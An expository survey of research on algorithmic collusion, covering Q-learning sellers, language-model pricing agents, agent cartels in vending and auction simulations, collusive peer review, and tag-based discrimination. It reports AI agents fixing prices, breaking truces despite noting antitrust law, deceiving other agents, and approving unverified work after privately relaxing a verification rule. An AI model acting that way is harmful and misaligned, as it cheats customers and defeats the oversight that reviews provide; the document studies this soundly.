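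For comparison, they filled tables with random numbers and ran the same test. Prices returned exactly to their old level in 70.4% of these trials, after 14 rounds on average, compared with 99.2% and 5 rounds for the trained sellers. Training made the return faster and more reliable, but prices often returned without any learning. The return is therefore not evidence for punishment. It is not evidence against it either, because a real scheme in which punishment eventually ends would also bring prices back from any starting point. The tables were large enough to hold such a scheme, since punishment rules worked when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote them in by hand.

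A better test is whether the rival's response makes undercutting unprofitable. The one-round cut is unprofitable, but a cheating agent doesn't have to stop after one round. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore calculated the most profitable plan against each frozen rival. The value iteration described earlier finds the best price for each of the 225 situations directly, so there is no need to list every plan.

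On average, the best plan earned 17.5% more than the seller's current behaviour, and in the most extreme case it earned 93.7% more. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already following a best plan. Both sellers were doing so in only one of the 1,024 pairs, so by this calculation the other 1,023 pairs were not at a Nash equilibrium.

A rival can punish a simple price cut and still be easy to exploit. In an invented example, the rival responds to nearly every cut by lowering its own price, but one entry in its table was hardly ever used in training. Under that entry, it charges 1.93 again after a round in which it charged 1.93 and its competitor charged 1.66. If the competitor can steer prices to this point, it can charge 1.66 forever and earn 0.41 per round instead of 0.32. Neither seller finds such plans, because both stopped experimenting long ago.

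This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who reported that about half their sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium and that sellers fell only 0.2% short of the best payoff on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the original calculation considered only single price changes in situations that arise in normal play. Training might also explain part of the gap, so they trained five more pairs to the original stopping rule. The one-round cut was still unprofitable in all five pairs, and the best plan gained 10.4%. Longer training seems to reduce the blind spots without removing them, although five pairs are a small sample. The calculation also assumes that the rival has stopped learning. A rival that kept learning would start to correct the faulty entry once a competitor exploited it.

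### Testing language models in cloned markets

Language models make forced price cuts harder to interpret because the same prompt can produce different prices. If a rival lowers its price after a forced cut, it might have done so anyway. Tran and Yu solve this by cloning a running market, including every agent's history and notes, and giving both copies the same seeds for all future random choices. They override one seller's price for one round in one copy, then let both continue. Without a forced cut, the copies gave identical answers in 94–98% of calls to a model on the researchers' own machines, but in 23–45% of calls to a model reached through OpenAI's online interface, where seeds work less reliably. The lower agreement makes the OpenAI results noisier but doesn't bias them.

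In one run with GPT-5.2, both sellers settled on a price of 1.81. A forced 10% cut lowers one seller's price to 1.63. The table shows what that seller earns if it returns to 1.81 in the next round and both sellers charge 1.81 after that. Without the cut, it would earn 0.328 in every round.

| Rival's price in the next round | Profit in the round of the cut | Profit in the next round | Total change, discounted |
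|---|---|---|---|
| 1.81 (no response) | 0.367 | 0.328 | +0.039 |
| 1.73 (partial response) | 0.367 | 0.286 | about 0 |
| 1.63 (full match) | 0.367 | 0.230 | −0.054 |

A seller could make the partial response in the middle row without intending to punish its rival. At these prices, a seller that maximises only its current profit lowers its price by about 0.43 for every unit its rival cuts. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as enforcement only if it is larger than that and the rival's cut is unprofitable. In this run, GPT-5.2 matched the cut in full.

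They add three checks. The first uses placebos, which are agents with no reason to collude, such as a model told that future profit doesn't count. If a placebo produces the same result as the original agent, enforcement can't explain that result.

Changing the currency unit reveals sellers that follow a fixed pricing rule. Multiplying every price and cost by ten leaves the market economically the same, so every equilibrium keeps its index. But a seller that always adds 0.50 to its cost has an index of 0.06 when the cost is 1 and −0.94 when the cost is 10, because it then charges 10.50 while the competitive price is 14.73.

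Finally, the test has to detect punishment by agents that are known to punish. Tran and Yu instructed Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, to hold the monopoly price and respond to any cut with a round of competitive pricing. The test detected the response, and the cut lost money. The test worked less well in the trading market when traders could see only the combined orders, because random orders often triggered the punishment by mistake. It could not distinguish the response to a real deviation from no response. Finding no enforcement is therefore weaker evidence that none exists in a market where agents can hardly observe one another.

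### Who enforces high prices

The next table gives the main results for pricing. The response is how much the rival lowers its price for each unit of the forced cut. A seller that cares only about current profit would respond by between 0.29 and 0.44. The Q-learners and Qwen3-8B faced the most profitable one-round cut, and the others faced a 10% cut.

| Agents | Price index | Response | Does the cut pay? | Diagnosis |
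|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 0.73 | 1.30 | No | Punish a one-round cut |
| Small model trained in self-play | 0.06 | 0.00 | No | Fixed markup near the competitive price |
| Small model trained against a copying rival | 1.17 | 0.00 | Yes | High prices without enforcement |
| Small model trained against a cheating rival | 1.16 | 1.00 | No | Enforcement by matching, in 4 of 9 training runs |
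| GPT-5.2, prompted | 1.23 | 1.01 | Unclear | Matches cuts |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 1.86 | 0.09 | Yes | Index changes with the currency |

The small model is Qwen3-0.6B, which Tran and Yu trained with its profits as the reward. In self-play, it learned to price about 0.50 above its cost and ignore its rival. Cutting its price would not raise its profit, but only because the price is already close to the competitive level. Its rival in training is a copy of itself that never systematically undercuts it, so the training doesn't reward it for responding to price cuts.

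The copying rival charges whatever the model charged in the previous round. Undercutting this rival raises the model's profit for one round, but then both sellers charge less, so the model learned to keep its price high. When Tran and Yu then paired the model with a copy of itself, both charged 2.00, twice their cost. But the model had not learned to punish price cuts. Neither seller responded when the other cut its price, and the one that cut gained 39% of a round's competitive profit.

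The cheating rival charges the monopoly price but cuts it by 10–25% in about half of all rounds. Only a costly price war stops the cuts, and each war stops them for ten rounds. The model could have earned 5% more by starting such wars than by any other response. But it started one only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities, too rarely to learn that wars were profitable, and it learned to match the rival's cuts instead. When Tran and Yu replaced one response in ten with a price war and let the model learn from the result, it started wars by itself, though mostly in situations like those in training.

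Matching was only a way to exploit a cheat, but it also made a 10% cut lose money when two copies of the model met. Both copies again charged 2.00, and each now matched the other's cuts. The enforcement was weak, because cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, and only four of nine training runs produced pairs that kept prices high and also made the 10% cut unprofitable.

This pair and the pair trained against the copying rival charge the same price and earn almost the same profit, and no one could tell them apart from a record of past prices. When Tran and Yu placed one model of each type in the same market, both still charged 2.00. The forced price cut identified the enforcer, because the model trained against the cheating rival matched its rival's cut in full, while the other did not respond.

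Among nine prompted pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cuts. But its prices settled in a cartel-like way between the competitive and monopoly levels in only two of eight runs, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. Tran and Yu rebuilt one of those two runs with the same history and notes but told the model to maximise only its current profit. Its response to a price cut fell from a full match to 0.40, no more than current profit would justify. This is good evidence that GPT-5.2 had been taking future profit into account rather than just copying a number from its prompt.

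Most of the other models seem to have anchored on the numbers they saw. Under Tran and Yu's own prompt, changing the currency moved the price index in six of seven cases. In trading, only 2 of 140 tests on agents not instructed to punish found a significant response, about as many as chance alone would produce.

Q-learners punished deviations in the pricing game, but in the trading market they did not react to them, and trading more aggressively was profitable. Their small orders came from the learning bias described earlier. A researcher who measured only order size would have reported strong collusion.

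### Do Q-learners punish or not?

Tran and Yu conclude that Q-learners punish in the pricing game, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso find no punishment mechanism in the same market. Their measurements don't conflict. Both found that the rival responds to a one-round price cut, that the cut usually doesn't pay, and that Q-learners also cut their prices after a rival raises its own. But only Lopes de Moraes and De Losso go on to look for the best long-term plan, and they find that it pays.

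Which test matters more depends on who might cheat. A competitor that knows nothing about its rival's software would probably try a lower price, see it fail and give up, so the learned response deters it. A competitor that owned a copy of the software could search for its weaknesses in a simulation before changing any real price. Collusion between Q-learners is therefore enforced against simple experiments but not against a well-informed opponent. It is neither clearly "genuine" nor clearly "spurious", and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe the deterrence as incomplete.

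Tran and Yu point out that the one-round test can also miss enforced collusion, because it would not detect a strategy that ignores brief price cuts and punishes only lasting ones. Testing longer deviations would help with both Q-learners and language models, but the exact calculation can't be done for a language model, which takes a long history as input and has no table of 225 situations.

### High prices without threats or mistakes

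All these tests assume that prices stay high either because sellers punish cuts or because somebody has failed to optimise. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that prices can stay high without punishment or a failure to optimise. In its model, one seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which guarantees that in the long run the seller earns at least as much as the best single price would have earned against the rival's actual prices. The other seller then looks for a profitable way to price against that algorithm.

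For example, suppose two sellers, A and B, offer identical goods, have no costs and can charge any whole number of dollars from 1 to 10. One customer arrives each round and buys from the cheaper seller. B charges $5 or $10 with equal probability each round, regardless of what A does. If A charges $9, it makes a sale half the time and earns $4.50 per round on average. If A charges $4, it always undercuts B but earns only $4. A's algorithm therefore learns to charge $9. B earns $2.50 per round on average, and customers pay an average of $7. If the sellers competed fully, they would charge $1 or $2 and earn at most $1 each per round.

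B can't threaten anyone, because it never responds to A's prices. B also has a reason not to undercut A's current price by charging $8 in every round, because A's algorithm would soon learn to charge $7 and B would sell nothing. A would lower its price only because doing so had become profitable, even though the cut might look like punishment. A punisher in the usual sense gives up some of its own profit to make a rival worse off.

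Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that some arrangements of this kind are Nash equilibria in the choice of algorithm, so neither seller could gain by switching algorithms. This result requires A's algorithm to have a stronger guarantee, called no swap regret, which means that no rule of the form "whenever you charged $9, charge $6 instead" would have noticeably raised A's past profit. The proofs guarantee only a small fraction of the monopoly price, but numerical tests suggest sellers can reach about 74% of it. The model has two sellers and a fixed number of customers who always buy, which makes high prices more attractive than in a market where customers can leave.

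Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that when both sellers of identical goods use common no-regret algorithms, prices fall to the competitive level. High prices appear when one seller learns and the other commits to a pricing policy that takes the learner into account. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) lists this as a route to high prices separate from spurious collusion and correlated errors. It also notes that deep Q-networks have no formal no-regret guarantee, so the theorem doesn't directly cover them.

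In the dollar example, forcing a one-round price cut would barely change either seller's behaviour, because B ignores the cut and A learns from many rounds at once. The test would correctly show that neither seller is punishing the other, but it would be wrong to infer that the high prices are a mistake the sellers will soon correct.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

If sellers enforce a high price by responding to cuts, the natural remedy is to make those responses slower or less certain, for example by limiting how quickly a seller can see its rival's prices. This makes the deterrence condition harder to satisfy. For a prompted model, the objective also matters, since changing a single sentence stopped GPT-5.2 from matching cuts in full. If enforcement appears only when a model competes against a copy of itself, a regulator would also want to know whether competing firms use the same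 model.

Hiding rivals' prices does little to change the prices of a seller that already ignores them. If the seller follows a fixed markup or anchors on a number in its prompt, its owner has to change the prompt or the training. If it has overlooked a profitable price cut, it needs more experience with lower prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites work in which Q-learners that experimented enough did not collude, but it also notes little evidence that firms use Q-learning widely. The firm may welcome such a correction, because it could earn more by undercutting its rivals.

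When high prices depend on two particular programs having trained together, another option is to introduce a new competitor or retrain one of the programs. Either change should break the pattern at first. But Calvano and colleagues' sellers rebuilt most of their collusion once they had learned to deal with a new partner, so a single disruption may lower prices only temporarily.

A ban on algorithms that make threats would not prevent the high prices in the dollar example. Earlier theoretical work that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues discuss suggests requiring pricing algorithms to have no swap regret. If both sellers meet this standard, average prices become competitive, but if only one does, prices can stay close to the monopoly level. A regulator would therefore have to check every seller in the market. It should also test how the sellers' software responds, because an agent's written reasoning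 is weak evidence of what drives its prices.

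## Agreements made in messages, and collusion beyond prices

In the pricing experiments so far, sellers could influence each other only through their prices. If agents can exchange messages, one can propose a price and the others can accept it, so they can settle on one of the many possible equilibria within a round or two. But the messages don't change the payoffs, so a seller that has promised to hold its price still gains by undercutting unless the others respond. A transcript can therefore show that agents tried to collude, but only data on prices and later behaviour can show whether they succeeded.

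### Price floors by the third round

A short experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests that such agreements can form quickly. Between three and eight agents played a pricing game in which all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on explicit price floors by round 3. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches, a proposal to divide the market as well as keep prices up.

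Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. Matching prices alone doesn't establish collusion, though Anthropic calls this collusion too, because competing sellers of identical goods also end up at the same price, close to cost. With a wholesale price of 10, matching at 10.01 would be fierce competition, but matching at 15 would not. Anthropic doesn't report the prices, the number of runs, the model or any competitive benchmark. The experiment shows that Claude agents can propose a cartel almost at once when they can communicate directly, but not how often they do or how much it costs customers.

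It is also unclear how long the price floors would have lasted. The grim trigger needs a discount factor of at least about 0.5 with two sellers of identical goods, and about 1 − 1/n with n sellers, which is 0.67 for three and 0.875 for eight. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, and they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their rewards. Anthropic attributes both results to how similarly copies of a model behave, which can evidently destroy cooperation as well as support it.

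### Auctions with a chat channel

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five buyers and five sellers, all language-model agents, traded for 30 rounds. Each seller's cost per lot was $80, and each buyer valued a lot at $100. The auction matched the highest bids with the lowest asks, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint of their bid and ask. An agent could trade one lot per round, so a session could have at most 150 trades. Using GPT-4.1, the researchers ran ten sessions in which sellers could message one another and ten in which they couldn't.

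When sellers could send messages, they asked for more than $90 on average, and their asks became more alike over time. When they couldn't, asks were no longer above $90 after the first ten rounds. A judge model given the sellers' private reasoning, but not their messages, also found significantly more intent to coordinate when sellers could send messages.

The sellers gained little from this. The table includes three further conditions, in which the sellers could send messages but also received a warning that a regulator was monitoring them, a threat from their chief executive to decommission them unless they kept healthy margins, or both. The last column is a rough estimate, total profit divided by the average margin.

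| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Approximate trades (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and monitoring | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, monitoring and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

Sellers that could talk held out for prices that buyers often refused, and the number of trades fell by almost half. Each missing trade lost $20 of possible gains, so buyers were much worse off, and sellers probably earned less than they would have without the channel. The margins of error on price and profit overlap between the first two rows, so the effect on actual trades is uncertain.

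Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between cost and value, but any price from $80 to $100 clears a market with five identical buyers and five identical sellers. An average of $90.52 is therefore compatible with perfect competition, and the agreement among sellers and the lost trades are better evidence of collusion. The results under pressure are also ambiguous, because the chief executive wrote that management was tracking the average price of closed trades, which gives each seller a reason to refuse low offers even without coordinating.

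A second auction experiment covers more models but measures less. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adapts an open benchmark in which three buyers and three sellers trade for eight rounds. The prompt tells each agent to maximise its cumulative profit and describes the agent as "solely an execution algorithm" whose risk checks happen elsewhere. Agents can message anyone in the market or stay silent.

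OpenAI's o3 model then read the game logs and scored how illegal each agent's conduct was, out of 10. Grok 4 scored 7 or more in 75% of games, DeepSeek R1 in 71%, o3 itself in 51%, Claude Opus 4 in 36% and Grok 3 Beta in 19%. In many of the quoted messages, sellers propose a minimum price or take turns winning. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the post doesn't state how many games each percentage is based on.

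The scores also cover conduct other than sellers' cartels. In some games, sellers could write only to buyers. DeepSeek R1 told a buyer what to bid, named its own ask and added "Undercut others", and the judge gave it 10 out of 10. A private deal may break the rules of a sealed-bid auction, but a seller that uses one to undercut its rivals is competing with them. The percentages are best read as how often a judge found suspicious messages, not how often prices rose.

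### Promises in a year-long business

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, each agent runs a vending machine at the same location as its rivals. The agents buy stock, set prices and deal with customers, and they can email, pay and trade with one another. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the goal as "maximize money balance over time". This goal does not reward an agent for obeying competition law or keeping its word.

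In July 2026, Andon Labs had GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic and Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI run competing vending machines. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, the agents knew that their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. Reece (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that all three were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. If every customer bought from the cheapest machine, the one-cent cut would have raised Sol's profit, averaged over all three machines' customers, from about 22 cents to 64 cents per customer.

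TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 also noted at one point that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, yet later proposed price floors or dividing up products anyway. These are signs of dishonest conduct, but a broken truce benefits customers, at least while the lower price lasts. We would also need to know how many truces each model joined to tell which was the least reliable partner. Despite breaking so many truces, Opus 5 finished second, with a final balance of about $7,000, compared with $7,400 for Sol and $3,200 for Kimi, according to TechFeed.

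Controlling a rival's supplies would be a more durable way to keep its prices up than a promise. Vending Times (2026) reports that Opus 5 also tried to act as a wholesaler. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes an earlier test in which Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". If a seller charges its rival $2.00 a bottle, the rival loses money on every sale below $2.00, so the seller doesn't need it to promise a price floor. This works only if the rival can't easily switch to another supplier.

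Successive models haven't become steadily more or less likely to form cartels. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed one in an earlier Arena round. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 joined cartels less than its predecessors did, though it also performed worse. Fable 5 was then the only model to start price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and Andon Labs saw it form price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

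### Measuring collusion where nothing has a price

Agents can also collude when they share a task or a resource. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let agents compete for a limited supply of cheap computing time. They found that two agents could speed each other through the queue while delaying the rest. Researchers can't compare such behaviour with a competitive price, so they need another benchmark.

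*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures collusion against the best result the whole group could have achieved. Its agents work on cooperative tasks, such as dividing up software tickets or transferring hospital patients, in which every combination of choices has a known total reward. The group's regret is the best possible total minus the actual one. A coalition of two or more agents counts as collusive if its choices raise this regret by at least a set amount.

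Suppose three agents each take one of four tickets, and two agents that take the same ticket both earn nothing. The rewards are:

| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 | Ticket 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 1 | 2 |

The group does best when A takes ticket 1, B takes ticket 3 and C takes ticket 2, for a total of 4 + 4 + 9 = 17. Now suppose A and B collude. A takes ticket 2, B keeps ticket 3, and both tell C that ticket 1 is gone, so C settles for ticket 4. The total falls to 6 + 4 + 2 = 12, a regret of 5. The coalition gains 2 and C loses 7.

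Regret also rises when agents are merely incompetent, so Nakamura and colleagues add a second measure that shows who benefits. They calculate each agent's loss, which is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. A and B each have a loss of 0, while C has a loss of 1 because it could have earned 1 more by taking ticket 1. The coalition's advantage is the outsiders' average loss minus its members' average loss, here 1 − 0 = 1.

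This measure can miss serious harm. If C had recognized the lie and taken ticket 1, it would have earned 3, still 6 less than in the best allocation. But the coalition's advantage would be zero, because C could not have done better by itself. Only the group's regret, which would be 17 − 13 = 4, would show a problem.

The main experiment gave two agents a private channel, without telling them to collude, and compared the results with runs in which all agents shared one public channel. Of 19 models, 11 showed a higher coalition advantage with the private channel. This is weak evidence of an effect, because if each model were equally likely to move up or down, 11 or more would rise about one time in three. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward, 15 models showed an increase, and 15 or more would rise by chance only about 1% of the time.

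A judge model also rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. With the private channel alone, the rating rose by at least one point for only 2 of the 19 models. The ratings and the coalition advantage were weakly negatively correlated across models, and some agents planned to collude in their messages but chose harmless actions. Auditors who read only the messages would therefore accuse some agents that did no damage and overlook others that did. This is another reason to be cautious about the auction scores from o3.

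Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a private channel gives agents more capacity to communicate as well as secrecy. In their example of an uninstructed exchange, one agent tells the other which job it is taking so that they don't duplicate work. Such a message may give the pair an advantage over agents without a private channel, but most people would call it good teamwork.

### Approving work that nobody checked

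Developers often have one AI agent review another's work. In *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (2026), Shi, Zhang and Yang designed a game in which such reviews fail. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Two agents play ten episodes and remember all of them. In each episode, each agent completes its own task, exchanges messages with the other, and accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows an agent to accept only after receiving the other's complete work log. But the logs are usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, and the message channel carries only about 1,000 characters per episode, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject.

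The reward instead favours accepting work without evidence. A correct verdict earns 10 points, even if the agent had no evidence for it. In runs with Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, the partner's work was right 87% of the time, so accepting blindly earned 8.7 points on average and rejecting blindly earned 1.3. After most rejections, the agent also learned that its verdict had been wrong.

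Across ten models, both agents accepted the other's work without the log at least once in 93.6% of runs. On a subset of ten task sequences, the share of episodes in which this happened ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. It was 82% for Claude Opus 4.6, which was the best at its own tasks. Better workers make the problem worse because an agent loses more by rejecting a partner's work when the partner is right more often.

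In the original runs, 98 of 100 Qwen agents wrote a private note relaxing the rule before they first accepted work without evidence. An agent that had been rejecting work switched to accepting in the next episode 64% of the time after such a note, compared with 11% after other notes. This harms whoever relies on the review. When Luo and colleagues ran the untrained Qwen model themselves, about one verdict in ten approved work that was wrong.

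This is collusion only in Idowu and colleagues' broad sense of a joint departure from the rules. An agent earns the same points for accepting whether or not its partner accepts too. If agents care only about points, mutual approval is a Nash equilibrium of a single episode and needs neither an agreement nor a threat. In a price cartel, by contrast, each member has a reason to cheat. A badly designed review process can therefore produce this pattern even if the agents have no interest in helping each other.

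### What remains when the reward stops or a partner leaves

If the reward alone kept the pattern going, removing the reward should end it. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono 2026) tested this in the same kind of game, using code-checking tasks and a narrower channel. Cahyono let pairs play until both agents had twice accepted without the log, then saved everything they remembered. He restarted the game several times from each saved history with one thing changed, using 15 histories for each of three models. This resembles Tran and Yu's cloned markets, although Cahyono's copies didn't share random choices. The table shows how often both agents accepted in the episodes that followed.

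| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continues, one agent replaced | 33% | 79% | 49% |
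| Reward continues, both replaced | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Pairs that had never received a reward didn't collude in any of their ten episodes, so the reward was needed to start the pattern. Afterwards, the agents' memory was enough to sustain it. They went on approving each other's work when approval no longer earned anything, despite the notice that the rule still applied. The drop to 56% for GPT-6-Luna wasn't consistent enough across histories to be statistically significant.

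Wiping both memories ended collusion every time, but deleting only part of them often didn't. Cahyono deleted either the past chat, the private notes or the reasons given for each verdict, and collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part. The exception was GPT-6-Luna without its chat history. Among DeepSeek agents, collusion stayed at or near 100% whichever part he deleted.

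Cahyono replaced one agent in a pair by wiping its memory and leaving its partner's intact. With no reward, the newcomer always rejected unverified work, so the pair stopped colluding. But the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. Telling GPT-6-Luna that its partner was new made no difference.

If the reward continued, the newcomer learned to accept as well. Within five episodes, collusion had formed again in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always colluded within five episodes, even when both were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer came from a different company.

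Cahyono contrasts this with the Q-learners whose collusion collapsed when researchers paired them with unfamiliar partners. In the review game, however, accepting earns the same reward with any partner, so an agent can carry the habit into a new pair unchanged, which makes the comparison less direct.

An unexplained 10-point penalty for each unverified approval left collusion at 66% for GPT-6-Luna and close to 100% for the others. Adding an audit message that named the violation reduced it to 19% for GPT-6-Luna, but only to 82% for DeepSeek and 86% for Gemini. When Cahyono removed the character limit so that complete logs could get through, and planted faulty work, the agents that had colluded approved that work in only 2 of 135 cases, so they weren't just repeating the word "accept".

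The rates probably overstate how persistent such behaviour is in general, because Cahyono studied only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes. He also couldn't establish whether price agreements would persist in the same way. He tried a two-seller pricing game and an auction with GPT-6-Luna, but new agents in those markets didn't reliably start out competing, so he couldn't distinguish a surviving agreement from the model's usual pricing.

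## Discrimination between groups of agents

Agents can settle into treating one group worse than another without exchanging messages, even when the groups differ only in a meaningless label. Axtell, Epstein and Young showed this in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (2001) with agents much simpler than Q-learners.

### A meaningless tag

Two agents meet at random and divide 100 units. Each demands 30, 50 or 70 without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each agent gets what it asked for; otherwise both get nothing. Every agent has a visible tag, say blue or green, which has no effect on what it can do. It remembers what recent partners of each tag demanded and usually makes the demand that would have earned the most against those partners. Occasionally it picks a demand at random.

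If x₃₀, x₅₀ and x₇₀ are the shares of remembered partners that made each demand, the expected payoffs are:

- demanding 30: 30
- demanding 50: 50 × (x₃₀ + x₅₀)
- demanding 70: 70 × x₃₀

Suppose a green agent remembers ten blue partners, of which two demanded 30, three demanded 50 and five demanded 70. It expects 30 from demanding 30, 25 from demanding 50 and 14 from demanding 70, so it demands 30 from blue partners. If several greens have had the same bad luck, blues start to meet greens that demand little. A blue that remembers eight greens demanding 30 and two demanding 50 expects 56 from demanding 70 and only 50 from demanding 50. It therefore demands 70, which gives the greens it meets more evidence that blues demand a lot.

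Once all blues demand 70 from greens and all greens demand 30 from blues, the norm is a Nash equilibrium, because a green that asks for 50 gets nothing and a blue that asks for 50 gives up 20. Greens may still split evenly among themselves, because they remember their interactions with each tag separately. Which tag gets the larger share is a matter of chance.

Random demands rarely undo the norm. Suppose agents remember 20 partners of each tag and choose at random one time in ten. A green then demands 50 from a blue about once in 30 meetings. An equal split looks better to a blue only if at least six of its last 20 green partners demanded 50, and the chance of that is about 35 in a million. Even then, the other greens still demand 30, so the blue soon returns to demanding 70. In the version without tags, Axtell, Epstein and Young found that random choices eventually favour the equal split,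 but the time this takes grows so quickly with the length of memory that a population may never reach it in practice.

### Being outnumbered

Two groups of equal size are equally likely to end up with the larger share. When the sizes differ, the smaller group can be more likely to get the smaller share, as Bruner (2019) found in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games* and O'Connor (2017) found in *The Cultural Red King Effect*.

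This happens because members of the smaller group learn about the other group faster. In a population of 90 blues and 10 greens that meet at random, 91% of a green's meetings are with blues, but only 10% of a blue's meetings are with greens. So a green needs about 22 meetings to collect 20 memories of the other group, and a blue needs about 198.

Suppose both groups start with the mix of demands from the first example, in which half the partners demand 70. The best reply for either group is to demand 30. The greens learn this first and lower their demands, while most blues have hardly met a green. By the time the blues have enough memories to act on, the greens they meet are demanding 30, so the blues' best reply is to demand 70.

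Learning quickly can also help. If 70% of early demands are for 30, 20% for 50 and 10% for 70, the best reply is 70, so the greens learn to demand more and the blues later learn to demand less. O'Connor nevertheless found that minorities tended to do worse in her models. Aversion to risk strengthened the effect, which makes sense because 30 is the only demand that always gets something. Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2021) then tested the idea on people in *On the Emergence of Minority Disadvantage*, and members of the smaller groups in their bargaining experiment ended up with less.

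This kind of discrimination would be hard to find by inspecting the agents one at a time. They all follow the same rule, and given the same memories, an agent would treat blues and greens identically. The inequality comes from the different memories the agents collect.

### Choosing partners by colour

The bargaining agents have to deal with whomever they meet. Agents that can choose their partners may judge them by a visible trait because it is easier to observe than the trait that matters. Economists call this statistical discrimination. *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021) tested whether reinforcement learners do this.

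In their game, six players cross a river in two-person boats to reach apples. A boat moves quickly if both rowers paddle. If one flails instead, the boat moves slowly and a partner who is paddling loses points. This is a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best as long as the partner cooperates too. The relevant trait is whether a player paddles, which others can see only during a race. The visible trait is the player's colour, purple or teal. Each player also wears a unique badge, so a learner could recognise a good partner in the next race.

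Each learner trained among 20 bots with fixed behaviour. Ten were purple and ten teal, and ten cooperated while ten defected. The researchers varied only the overlap between colour and behaviour, in 11 steps. At the midpoint, five bots of each colour cooperated, so colour did not predict behaviour. At either end, all the cooperators were the same colour. The researchers then tested each learner over 50 episodes with unfamiliar bots whose colour was unrelated to their behaviour. Any preference for one colour in these tests therefore came from training.

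The study compared two learning methods, A3C and the more advanced V-MPO, each with and without an LSTM, a recurrent network that retains information over time. Without an LSTM, a learner can't remember how a partner rowed in an earlier race. Each episode had two or eight races.

A simple model shows the value of such memory. Suppose two cooperators earn 3 each, a cooperator paired with a defector earns 0, and half of all first partners cooperate.

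| Way of choosing partners | Total over two races | Total over eight races |
|---|---|---|
| Choose by colour, never leave a partner | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Choose by colour, leave a partner that defects | 3.8 | 21.0 |
| Choose by colour once, then by everyone's observed behaviour | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| Know from the start who cooperates | 6.0 | 24.0 |

Relying on colour alone therefore costs the learner half of what it could earn, and the total loss grows with the number of races.

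To measure discrimination, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues counted how often each learner shared a boat with purple cooperators (PC), purple defectors (PD), teal cooperators (TC) and teal defectors (TD):

discrimination index = |PC − TC| + |PD − TD| − |PC − PD| − |TC − TD|

The first two terms measure sorting by colour, and the last two measure sorting by behaviour. A learner that rows 20 times each with purple cooperators and purple defectors, and five times each with the two teal types, scores 15 + 15 − 0 − 0 = 30. If it rows 20 times each with cooperators of both colours and five times each with defectors, it scores −30. Random choice gives a score between −10 and 10 in 95% of cases, and an exclusive preference for one colour gives 28 to 48.

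| Learner | Two races: first, last | Eight races: first, last |
|---|---|---|
| Without an LSTM | 17.8, 21.4 | 8.7, 13.2 |
| With an LSTM | 17.8, 14.1 | 6.8, 4.6 |

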